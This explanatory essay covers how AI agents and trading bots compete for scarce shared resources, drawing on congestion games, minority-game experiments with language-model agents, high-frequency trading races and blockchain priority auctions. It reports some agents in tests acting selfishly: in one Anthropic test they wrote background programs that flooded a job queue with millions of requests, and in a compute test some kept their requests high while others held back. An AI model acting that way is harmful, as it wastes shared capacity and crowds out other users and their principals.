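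The slow half lose nothing in absolute terms, because they would also have waited 10 seconds in the crowded outcome. But they do lose if all ten agents are racing to book the same ticket. If the agents took turns, each would wait 15 seconds over two rounds, an average of 7.5 per round, so their waits would even out. Efficiency therefore requires unequal waits in any one round, but not a lasting rank. Someone would have to enforce the turns, because an agent could save 4 seconds by cheating when it is its turn to use its private tool.

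Researchers have studied this trade-off in road and data networks. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* examines how unfairly a plan that minimizes total travel time can treat individual users. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) argues against judging a plan by its worst-off user, since one outlier can determine the result. Judged that way, a platform where one agent in a thousand waits twice as long as the others would score no better than one where half of them do. The paper instead measures the average envy among users.

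### What makes crowding unequal

In any equilibrium of the basic game, agents' waits differ by no more than the delay that one additional user adds, because an agent would switch to any tool that was faster by more than that. Milchtaich cites an experiment in which six small fish received food from both ends of a tank. On average, they divided themselves between the ends in proportion to the food, so none could eat more by moving.

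This levelling requires that every agent be free to use every tool and that all agents place the same load on the tools. Each tool must also treat its users alike and slow down gradually instead of turning agents away. If any of these conditions fails, the results can be unequal.

Permissions are the simplest case. Suppose the owner of the shared tool bars three of the ten agents. The other seven use it and wait 7 seconds each, the three barred agents wait 10 seconds each, and nobody can do better by switching. The difference will last as long as the ban. The total wait is 79 seconds, less than the 100 seconds that free access can lead to, because the ban stops the tool from filling up.

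Milchtaich studied a more general version in which each player has its own payoffs, so a forbidden tool can be represented as one with a very low payoff. If each player uses one resource at a time, an equilibrium still exists. The game usually no longer has a potential function, and players who keep switching to their best option may cycle without settling. But if they move one at a time in random order, they will almost certainly reach an equilibrium eventually. Unequal access therefore doesn't have to make a population unstable, and the excluded agents may have no move that improves their position.

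Agents can also differ in how heavily they load a tool. Suppose one of the ten sends jobs five times as large as an ordinary agent's. If it and five others use the shared tool, the wait there rises to 10 seconds, and the remaining four would wait longer if they joined. All ten agents then wait equally long, but the heavy one gets half of the shared tool's output. A principal who runs five ordinary agents gets the same advantage. Milchtaich shows that when players differ in both their payoffs and their weights, and have more than two resources to choose from, there may be no stable arrangement.

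The order of arrival matters if a tool finishes one job before it starts the next. In the example, the shared tool does one second of work for each agent but works on all the jobs at once, so they all finish after ten seconds. If it took the jobs in turn, the first agent would wait one second and the tenth would wait ten. The total wait would fall from 100 seconds to 55, and no agent would wait longer, but the Gini coefficient of the waits would rise from 0 to 0.30. An agent that always arrives first, perhaps because its connection is faster, ranks above the others.

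### El Farol and other games with a hard limit

When a tool slows down under crowding, all its users share the delay. With a hard limit, users get full service until the limit is reached, and then one more can spoil it for everyone. The classic example is the El Farol Bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) explains that it is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Everyone would like to go, but the evening is no fun if the bar is crowded, and people have to decide independently. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

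Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the El Farol bar problem into the minority game in 1997. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) gives the rules. An odd number of players choose between two options, and those who picked the less popular one win. Each player has several methods for predicting the next round and tracks how well each method would have done. If all players used the same prediction rule, they would get stuck in cycles or leave capacity unused.

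A hard limit also changes which outcomes are stable. Suppose four agents share a resource with two places. In a common version of the game, an agent scores +1 if it goes and the resource isn't overloaded, or if it stays away and the resource is overloaded. Otherwise it scores −1. If two agents always go and the other two never do, the resource is full but not overloaded, so the first two score +1 and the others score −1. An agent that stays away can't improve its score by going, because it would cause an overload and still score −1. The arrangement is therefore stable, and it is a strict hierarchy among agents that started out identical.

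Whether agents would end up there depends on how they learn. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, cite Duncan Whitehead's 2008 theoretical work predicting that players who learn from rewards will sort themselves into permanent goers and permanent abstainers. Results from experiments with people are less clear. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports that when people decide whether to enter a market with limited room, the number of entrants comes close to the capacity, but individual behaviour remains hard to predict.

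The four agents could also decide at random whether to use the resource. If each uses it with probability C/N, here one half, average demand equals capacity, but the resource overloads in 31.25% of rounds. Chance decides who gets in, so no agent ranks above another.

Coin flips work reasonably well because they are independent. Mori and Johnson give a formula for what happens when they aren't. If each of *N* agents goes with probability *p*, and the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand *A* is

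$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices, the variance of total demand is almost eleven times what it would be if the agents chose independently. Demand then swings far above capacity in some rounds and far below it in others. Agents that run on the same model and see the same history are likely to make correlated choices, which is the main reason to expect trouble when language models play such games.

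### Experiments that recorded winners and losers

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson ran a game of this kind in which seven agents competed for a resource with one to six places. The agents used models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families with 124 million to 410 million parameters, far smaller than the models that run today's agents. Johnson chose them to represent software that runs on a car or medical device without a reliable connection.

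In each round, an agent's model received a list of digits showing how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and it predicted the next digit. A separate program then used the capacity to work out *r*, the probability, according to that model, that there would be room. The agents knew neither the capacity nor the number of rivals. Each one also had a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and the program made it try for the resource with probability

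$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)$$

An agent with *p* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. Agents scored +1 or −1, as in the four-agent example. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Identical agents that flip coins weighted to match the capacity |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
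| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt to rewards |
| 5 | The same as level 4, plus a mechanism that sorts agents into groups |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically and ran each of the other levels 20 times, with different random seeds, for 500 rounds at every capacity. When the scarcity ratio C/N was below about 0.5, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least, and the identical agents that learned overloaded it most. Above that ratio, the order changed, and levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads when the resource had room for more than about 60% of the agents. The order changed at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

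Group size explains much of this. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. When capacity is very short, the split helps because three agents moving together cause smaller swings in demand than seven. When capacity is plentiful, the groups are too small to fill it, and demand varies more than necessary. With 15 agents, adding the grouping mechanism reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and increased them by 8.9 points at 0.67.

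Johnson also recorded how individual agents did, and the differences were large. With a single place, the followers at level 5 won 84.2% of the time, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. An agent also "wins" when it holds back during an overload. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so even if the followers got the resource in all of them, more than 75 of their 84 percentage points came from holding back. Holding back is little help to an agent that needs the resource to finish its task.

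The groups are weak evidence about AI agents because Johnson built them into the experiment. A separate program assigned agents to groups, tracked their loyalty and moved them when their loyalty fell too low. Johnson acknowledges it is an open question whether agents would form such groups through repeated interaction alone. The experiment is best read as a simulation of how group size and capacity interact, in which small language models supply the forecasts.

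Mori and Johnson tried a similar game with larger models, in 43 runs of three or four agents each. They told the agents the number of players and the capacity, and asked each one to decide and give a reason. With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Both groups did worse than if each agent had flipped a coin, which would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds.

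The comparison between large and small models is shaky because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the researchers assigned to the agents. In games with three large-model agents and one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, while optimistic ones did so in 89%. The larger models are also more than a year old. The safer conclusion is that neither group learned to randomize, even after up to 100 rounds of feedback.

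Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents from all the runs into three groups by behaviour. They don't list the share of rounds in which an agent got the resource, but it equals the share in which the agent asked minus the share in which it asked and the resource overloaded, both of which they list.

| Group | Share of agents | Asked for the resource | Asked during an overload | Got the resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
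| "Aggressive" | 27% | 59% of rounds | 21% of rounds | 38% of rounds |
| "Opportunistic" | 48% | 85% of rounds | 74% of rounds | 11% of rounds |
| "Conservative" | 25% | 20% of rounds | 18% of rounds | 2% of rounds |

The "aggressive" agents asked less often than the "opportunistic" ones but got more than three times as much of the resource. Three of the "conservative" agents went 100 rounds without getting any. An overload alarm wouldn't detect this, even though a device that never gets the resource would be useless to its owner.

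This is inequality in access, but it doesn't amount to a hierarchy. The groups combine agents from different games, so members of the top group were often not competing with members of the bottom one. The instructions also explain part of the pattern, since 58% of the agents told to be cautious ended up in the "conservative" group. The group figures are also hard to reconcile with the headline result. Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in the "aggressive" group, whose members asked during an overload in 21% of rounds. But with two places available, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to ask, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent asked during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The two results may come from different runs.

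Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested more directly whether a better model puts an agent ahead. They had 11 agents play the minority game, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All the agents got the same prompt, and none knew which model the others used. A win scored +1 and a loss −1.

| Agents with the stronger model | Their average score per round | Average score of the others | Difference |
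| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

A single agent with the stronger model did slightly better than the agents with the cheaper model, although it still lost more often than it won. Two or three such agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the agents with the cheaper model. When all 11 agents used the stronger model, they lost 0.40 per round, compared with 0.26 when all used the cheaper one. Eleven agents flipping coins would lose about 0.25, so the cheaper model did roughly as well as chance.

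The researchers' explanation begins with a slight lean among the weaker agents, each of which picks one side with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent notices the lean and picks the other side with probability *q*. If a fraction *f* of the agents are strong, the two pulls balance when 2ε(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*, which gives

$$f^* = \frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon + 2q - 1}$$

Above this share, the stronger agents themselves cause the crowding they are trying to avoid. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737 from games with zero or one strong agent. With these values, the formula gives a tipping point of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The measured value was 0.13.

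The match is weak evidence because the prediction could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, the lone agent's edge of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, and each row of the table rests on two or three runs. The reversal could also occur without the stronger model predicting what the other agents will choose, because six agents out of 11 that tend to follow the same rule will usually be the majority whichever side they choose.

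Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use to break ties with its copies. The stronger agents' choices became less alike in two of the three settings that allowed a comparison, but their advantage did not return. Only 58% of their choices matched the ones they would have made by following the number, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is mildly reassuring about hierarchies based on better models, because an advantage that many agents share can cancel itself out when success depends on being different from the others. It wouldn't cancel out in a queue where the better-placed agent always goes first. Results from one pair of models in an abstract game are also weak evidence for any claim about deployed agents.

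### Experiments that recorded only the waste

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* includes a test that its authors call a "race for compute". Five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). In each of five rounds, every agent asks for between 2 and 8. If the total request *X* is over 20, the server cuts everyone back, and an agent that asked for *x* gets

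$$x\left(\frac{20}{X}\right)^2$$

If all five ask for 4, they each get 4. If one asks for 8 instead, the total request is 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. Within the permitted range, an agent gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do, so a purely selfish agent will ask for 8. When all five do, the total request is 40 and each gets 2, so half of the server's power is wasted. Like the ten agents crowding onto the shared tool, selfish agents would end up equal and badly off.

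The language models behaved somewhat like this. The researchers tried three sets of instructions: one put the agent's own quality first, one put avoiding cutbacks first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The last two led to less waste than the first, but cutbacks occurred under all three, even though the agents received a report after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to reduce theirs. Shares are proportional to requests, as in proportional bidding but without a price, so an agent that asked for 8 got twice as much as one that held back at 4. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* scores each round by how much the server had to cut and doesn't measure that inequality.

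Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their motivating example is a rate-limited API that many assistants share, each working for a different user. An assistant can use the API heavily or hold back to keep it available. If too many use it heavily, everyone's requests slow down.

Having hundreds of agents call a model every round would be expensive, so the researchers had the models write strategies in advance and turn them into programs. They collected 9,216 strategies, some selfish and some public-spirited, from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The programs then played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a pot that is doubled and divided equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least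 half contribute. In the common pool game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that grows back, and if they all take a lot in the first round, nothing is left.

Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. After 2,000 generations of copying, total welfare depended heavily on the size of the groups the agents played in. In the table, 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest.

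| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games, leaving at most 19% of users with public-spirited ones. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who earn a lot, and others copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64, so the users who look successful are mostly the ones taking advantage of their groups.

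Willis and colleagues report total welfare but not how it was divided. Users copied those who earned more, so earnings must have been unequal along the way. But once nearly everyone had copied the selfish strategies, few cooperators were left to exploit. The researchers told the models which attitude to take and assumed how users would imitate each other, so the result shows where such copying leads in these games. It doesn't measure how selfish deployed agents are.

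Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most extreme waste. The company asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

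Anthropic attributes failures of this kind to agents behaving too much alike. In another of its tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their shared code the same name. When copies of one model face the same shortage, they are likely to think of the same trick, and a trick that would help one agent stops working when everyone uses it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules. The usual remedy, waiting longer after each refusal, would also have reduced the flood, provided nearly all the agents followed it.

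The company does not report which agents got the 117 jobs. If they all sent requests equally often, luck probably decided, and the outcome was close to that of the crowded tool, where all the agents did equally badly. But if their rate limits differed and each request had the same small chance of success, an agent that could send 30 requests a second would get about 30 times as many jobs every day as an agent limited to one request a second.

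## Speed and priority in financial and blockchain markets

Trading programs have competed for years to have their orders processed first, and exchanges and blockchains keep detailed records of which ones won. Market microstructure is the branch of economics that studies how trading rules affect prices and who gains. Its evidence comes from real systems, but the competitors are trading programs, so the findings apply to AI agents only by analogy.

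### How an order book rewards the first arrival

Most stock exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price or better, and the book is the list of offers that nobody has taken yet. When a new order can trade, the exchange matches it with the best price on the list. If several offers have the same price, the one that has waited longest goes first. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order it receives them.

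Suppose a dealer offers 1,000 shares at $100.00. The price of a closely related contract then jumps in another city, and the shares are now worth $100.05. Everyone with a data feed can see this, and anyone who buys the dealer's shares at the old price gains $50. Four messages reach the exchange within 12 microseconds (millionths of a second) of each other.

| Arrival after the news | Message | Result |
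| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 microseconds | Trader A buys 1,000 shares | A gains $50 |
| 107 microseconds | Trader B buys 1,000 shares | Fails, no shares left |
| 109 microseconds | The dealer cancels the offer | Too late, the dealer has lost $50 |
| 112 microseconds | Trader C buys 1,000 shares | Fails, no shares left |

B took 7% longer than A and got nothing. If A's equipment is always 7 microseconds faster, A will win every such race, however small that lead is compared with the time the news took to travel. Economists use the term latency arbitrage for profiting from a faster reaction to information that everyone can see.

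### The argument for trading in batches

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that continuous trading itself is at fault. They studied two securities that track the S&P 500 share index. The two prices move together almost perfectly over a minute, but their median correlation at one millisecond is below 0.01, because one price always moves slightly before the other. The fastest trader can profit from each gap, and the researchers estimated that these opportunities were worth about $75 million a year for this pair alone.

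Equal speed would not remove the prize, because the exchange still has to process somebody's message first. Suppose six equally fast firms compete, and one of them has posted the stale offer. It cancels in time with probability 1/6 and loses *L* with probability 5/6. By posting, it also gives up a 1/6 chance of taking *L* from another firm. With *N* firms, the total cost of posting an offer is

$$\frac{N-1}{N}L + \frac{1}{N}L = L$$

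A firm will post offers only if its ordinary customers cover this cost by paying a wider spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. The number of firms cancels out, so customers pay for the whole prize however many firms compete for it.

The firms spend much of that money on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5 milliseconds. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of price gaps between the two index securities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. Firms had to be faster to profit from a gap, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, since the firms would do better if none of them invested, but a firm that stops investing loses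 to those that continue.

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them all at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, A, B and C all get their orders in, and the dealer has time to cancel. If the dealer doesn't cancel, the three traders bid for the same 1,000 shares and push the price up to about $100.05, so the dealer gets most of the $50.

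### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Researchers had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, which never change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator had required the London Stock Exchange to hand over all the traffic for 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. The exchange timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the network, after which the sender could no longer speed it up.

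The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side, at almost the same moment. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange put it ahead.

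Three firms won about 55% of the races and made 66% of the losing attempts. The top six won 82% and made 87% of the losing attempts. Since these firms had an even larger share of the losses than of the wins, they must have dominated by entering nearly every race, not by winning every race they entered. The bigger divide was between firms that raced and firms that only had offers on the book. The top six took about 80% of the shares that changed hands in races but supplied only 42%, so on balance they were taking offers from everyone else. In a version of the model with slow dealers, a dealer caught in a race always loses.

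The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of races had lost money one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They put the total at stake at £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Ordinary savers would not notice the cost, but the total is large enough to fund heavy spending on cable.

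### What defenders of fast trading reply

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, found that fast traders also make prices more accurate by trading in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. They do this with orders that accept other traders' offers, the same general kind of order that wins races. It's hard to say how much an investor gains when a price is right a few milliseconds sooner, and the study doesn't establish whether that gain is worth the cost of the race.

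The Taiwan Stock Exchange, then the largest venue that traded in batches, switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* This was the opposite of the change Budish and colleagues recommend. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with an obvious interest in the answer, reviewed the evidence in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) and concluded that continuous trading brings more volume, narrower spreads and steadier prices. But Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* that losses to better-informed or faster traders rose substantially after the switch, as the theory predicts, while other trading costs fell by less. Volume did rise, though they think latency arbitrage probably explains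 it.

Batch auctions have problems of their own. Eibelshaeuser and Smetak show in a model that batch auctions let dealers charge a markup even under perfect competition, though a small rule change removes it. In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), a shorter interval between auctions makes it more likely that only one fast trader gets an order in, and that trader can then act as a monopolist. Fast traders still earn less in that model than under continuous trading.

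Jagannathan notes that frequent batch auctions have not caught on despite their apparent advantages, and suspects that academic models are missing something. One possible reason is that exchanges would lose income by ending the race for speed. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which introduces a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees.

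### Bidding for priority on a blockchain

Blockchains are a closer comparison to AI agents because automated programs compete for shared computation on them. A network such as Ethereum in effect runs users' programs on one shared computer and processes their transactions in batches called blocks. It measures computing work in units of gas. Each sender offers a price per unit, and whoever assembles the block (a miner, in Ethereum's early years) normally puts the transactions with the highest price first.

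In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) observed bots using these prices to outbid each other, which they call priority gas auctions. In November 2018, someone mistakenly offered to buy an obscure digital token at ten times the market rate. A bot that bought the tokens elsewhere and sold them to this person would make about $267. Two bots detected the mistake and sent 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds, starting at around 25 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency).

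The miner's block ended the contest after about five seconds, when one bot had bid 134.02 gwei and the other 133.76. The winner paid about $5 in fees and kept about $260. The other bot, which had bid 0.2% less, made nothing and still paid about $1.50 because the network charges for failed attempts too. Later bids, which went above 8,800 gwei, had no effect.

Bidding usually didn't use up the profit from these trades. Across 138,948 of them, the winning bot kept a median of 65% of what the opportunity was worth, and most opportunities attracted only one bot. A few bots took most of the profits, sometimes for months on end, but several leading bots dropped out when their owners failed to update them.

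Building a faster cable to save three milliseconds uses up labour and materials, whereas bidding for priority transfers money to whoever runs the queue.

### Searching by failed request

On newer and cheaper networks, bots can afford to send transactions without knowing whether a profitable trade exists. In June 2025, Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* described one such bot on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from controlling the order of transactions.) Each of the bot's transactions checked prices on dozens of exchanges and made a trade only if it found a profitable one. For each success, the bot sent about 350 transactions that found nothing.

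One trading bot on the Base blockchain used an average of 132 million units of gas per successful trade, and one of those trades yielded 12 cents. That average is about 650 times the gas the trade itself requires, and roughly what the whole network used in five seconds in early 2025. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base added capacity for 11 million more units of gas a second, and trading bots used almost all of it. In February, they used about 56% of the network's gas but paid 14% of its fees. Two operators sent more than 80% of this bot traffic, which was easy to miss because they kept changing the contracts they sent it through.

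Flashbots blames a combination of four conditions: a transaction can contain a program that decides what to do when it runs, pending transactions are hidden from other traders, fees are low, and bots cannot bid directly for a place in the order. Flashbots has a stake in this diagnosis because it is developing auctions that would address the last condition.

Later research broadly supports this picture but gives more reason for optimism. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that spam used around a quarter of the gas on Base during 2025, a lower figure than Flashbots', partly because it covers a longer period. Its model predicts that the last units of capacity a network adds will serve mostly spam, but that spam's share of the total will level off as the number of users grows. In December 2025, Base introduced a minimum price per unit of gas and then raised it in steps. Spam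 fell from about 26% of gas to below 9% over the following months, while other use held steady or grew.

Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, explain the bots' choice with the example of a bookshop. A collector will pay $500 for a first edition that a shop is about to receive and sell for $400. The shop's website updates every ten minutes. Alice waits for the update and then offers a large tip for quick service. Bob repeatedly checks the live inventory, which slows the shop's system, and buys the book if he finds it first.

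Their model shows when it pays to be Bob. Let κ be the value of the opportunities a bot can reach in a given time, divided by its costs. Waiting bots enter the market until they just break even, which happens when there are κ_wait of them. A single probing bot then has to share its opportunities with all of those. Its requests are also bulkier, so they stay in the race only with probability η. It makes a profit if

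$$\eta\,\kappa_{\text{probe}} > \kappa_{\text{wait}}$$

Suppose a waiting bot can reach $10 of opportunities an hour at a cost of $1, and a probing bot can reach $20 at a cost of $1.60. That is $10 of opportunities per dollar spent for waiting and $12.50 for probing, so probing is the better choice if η is above 0.8. If the network then charges more for each request, raising the waiting bot's cost to $1.05 and the probing bot's to $2.50, the figures become about $9.50 and $8. Probing is then worse than waiting even if its requests always arrive in time (η = 1).

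Base's records from June 2025 to February 2026 fit this fairly well. Probing bots made 23% of the arbitrage trades and 95% of the spam. A change that divided blocks into smaller slices drove out the bots with the largest requests, and the minimum price drove out those that found too few opportunities to cover the cost of their failed attempts.

### Who wins when an operator sells the fast lane

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, has sold priority openly since April 2025 through a system called Timeboost, which auctions an express lane for one minute at a time. The highest bidder gets sole use of the lane and pays the second-highest bid, while everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) studied 494,608 of these auctions in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, using a dataset that now runs to April 2026.

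Three companies won 99.74% of the rounds. Two were trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and the third, Kairos, resells its access one transaction at a time. From mid-February 2026, Kairos won about 91% of rounds on average, apparently because the two trading firms had begun to buy from it instead of bidding against it. The typical price then fell from between $10 and $30 a round to $5.65. Because Kairos has many customers, its share overstates the concentration among the lane's end users. But an auction with an average of 2.4 bids offers little protection against a few large buyers.

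Priority didn't end the waste, either. About 30% of transactions in the express lane failed, compared with about 13% of all transactions on the network. The winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks in an average round, and other traders still had a 200-millisecond delay while it was idle.

Trading on Ethereum has also become more concentrated. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied traders who profit from price differences between ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges and those that run on the blockchain. Nineteen of them made an estimated $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, before paying for their place in the block, and three took about three-quarters of it. The number of major traders active fell from 23 to 11. Some traders had exclusive arrangements with the companies that now assemble blocks, which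 could be one way an early lead compounds. Those traders handed over most of their gains, but Wu and colleagues think each side helped the other strengthen its position in its own market.

### How far the analogy reaches AI agents

In financial and blockchain markets where speed and priority matter, a small group of participants regularly wins under several different sets of rules. Whether the same happens among AI agents depends on whether they compete under similar conditions.

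Competition among AI agents most resembles these markets when a single prize goes to whoever is first or bids most, such as the last seat at a given fare, a hospital appointment, or a rental GPU server that another customer has just released. An agent that keeps checking whether the server is free does what Bob does in the bookshop. The agents that flooded the job queue in Anthropic's bandwidth test behaved much like the bots on Base.

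Microseconds will rarely matter to an agent that has to consult a language model, since a reply usually takes seconds. If the agent needs the model's judgment before acting, for instance to check an unusual offer, a model that writes 2.5 times as fast could win by cutting a ten-second delay to four. But if the agent only needs to take a simple action when something becomes available, it can write a short program for that, as Anthropic's agents did. In a race between such programs, connections and rate limits matter more than the intelligence of the models that wrote them.

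The analogy to these markets is much weaker for divisible resources, which make up most of what agents use. If agent B's request reaches a model server 7 microseconds after agent A's, the server may well run both together, or B may wait for one more job to finish, but B doesn't lose the whole prize. Lasting inequality in ordinary model access is therefore more likely to come from providers' service tiers than from small differences in speed. A deadline can still turn shared capacity into a single prize, for example when the server has time for only one more job before an auction closes.

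The bidding war of 2018 also depended on the bots seeing each other's bids. A model provider's customers can't see each other's requests, and where priority has a posted price, nobody can outbid a rival who also pays it. This rules out a bidding war, but it may encourage customers' agents to search by trial and error. Hidden queues are one of the conditions that led blockchain bots to do so, and *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026), the full version of the Category Labs study, predicts that encrypting pending transactions would increase spam further.

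Finally, a single company sets the queue for its own models and can change the rules quickly. OpenAI already counts failed requests against an account's limit, which discourages probing much as Base's minimum price does. But having one operator doesn't guarantee a fair queue. Arbitrum also has a central operator, and its express lane went almost entirely to three companies.

The operator's income may even depend on spam. In Category Labs' model, spam brings in the most fees under the same conditions in which it harms users most. A model provider that sells priority faces a milder version of this conflict, because customers have more reason to pay for fast service when the standard service is slow. Competition limits how slow it can let the standard service become. A provider can also only restrict the principals it can identify. A principal who spreads a fleet of agents over many accounts,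 as the operators on Base did with their contracts, could keep probing despite a limit meant to stop it.

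## How small differences grow into lasting ranks

A trading firm that wins races can spend the profits on a faster connection and win more of them. An AI agent could get ahead the same way if it spends its earnings on more compute or better tools and uses them to earn more. The money normally belongs to the agent's principal, so this reinvestment happens through an account or a fleet of agents, and it stops if the principal withdraws the earnings.

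Suppose two agents each start with 100 hours of computing time, and one earns a return of 6% every round while the other earns 5%. The extra percentage point could come from something as minor as better use of the cache. If both principals reinvest everything, the agents have about 33,900 and 13,150 hours after 100 rounds, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. The ratio doubles every 73 rounds for as long as the growth continues. If the agents instead earned a flat 6 and 5 hours a round, they would have 700 and 600 hours after 100 rounds, and the ratio could never exceed 1.2 to 1. So a difference this small matters much only when growth is multiplicative, meaning that each round's gain is proportional to what the agent already has.

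### Luck alone can create ranks

Now suppose all agents are equally good, and each has an equal chance of gaining or losing 20% of its hours every round. An agent's expected hours stay at 100, because gains and losses are the same size. But one gain and one loss leave an agent with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it had, so the typical agent loses 4% every two rounds. After 100 rounds, the median agent has 0.96⁵⁰ of its starting hours, or about 13%.

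| Winning rounds out of 100 | Hours at the end | Share of agents that win at least this often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 50 | 13 | 54% |
| 56 | 148 | 14% |
| 60 | 749 | 3% |

In a very large population, the 3% of agents with 60 or more wins would hold slightly over half of the hours, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.85. The ranks would also tend to last. Of any two of these agents, the one ahead after 100 rounds would still be ahead after 200 about three times out of four, although neither is better than the other. An observer who saw only the result would probably look for a reason the top agents deserved their rank.

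Inequality can arise without compounding. In *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described Sugarscape, a simulated grid where sugar grows back after agents harvest it, faster and thicker in some areas. Each turn, an agent moves to the richest free square it can see, collects the sugar and burns some of it to stay alive. Agents differ in how far they can see and how quickly they burn sugar. Even from a fairly equal start, a few agents end up with large stocks and most with small ones.

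In the basic version of Sugarscape, agents can't spend sugar on better eyesight, so the rich ones don't get any better at harvesting. They got rich because they started with useful traits in a good location and kept accumulating sugar. An AI agent can spend its earnings on something like eyesight, such as a paid search tool or a stronger model, so its advantage can compound.

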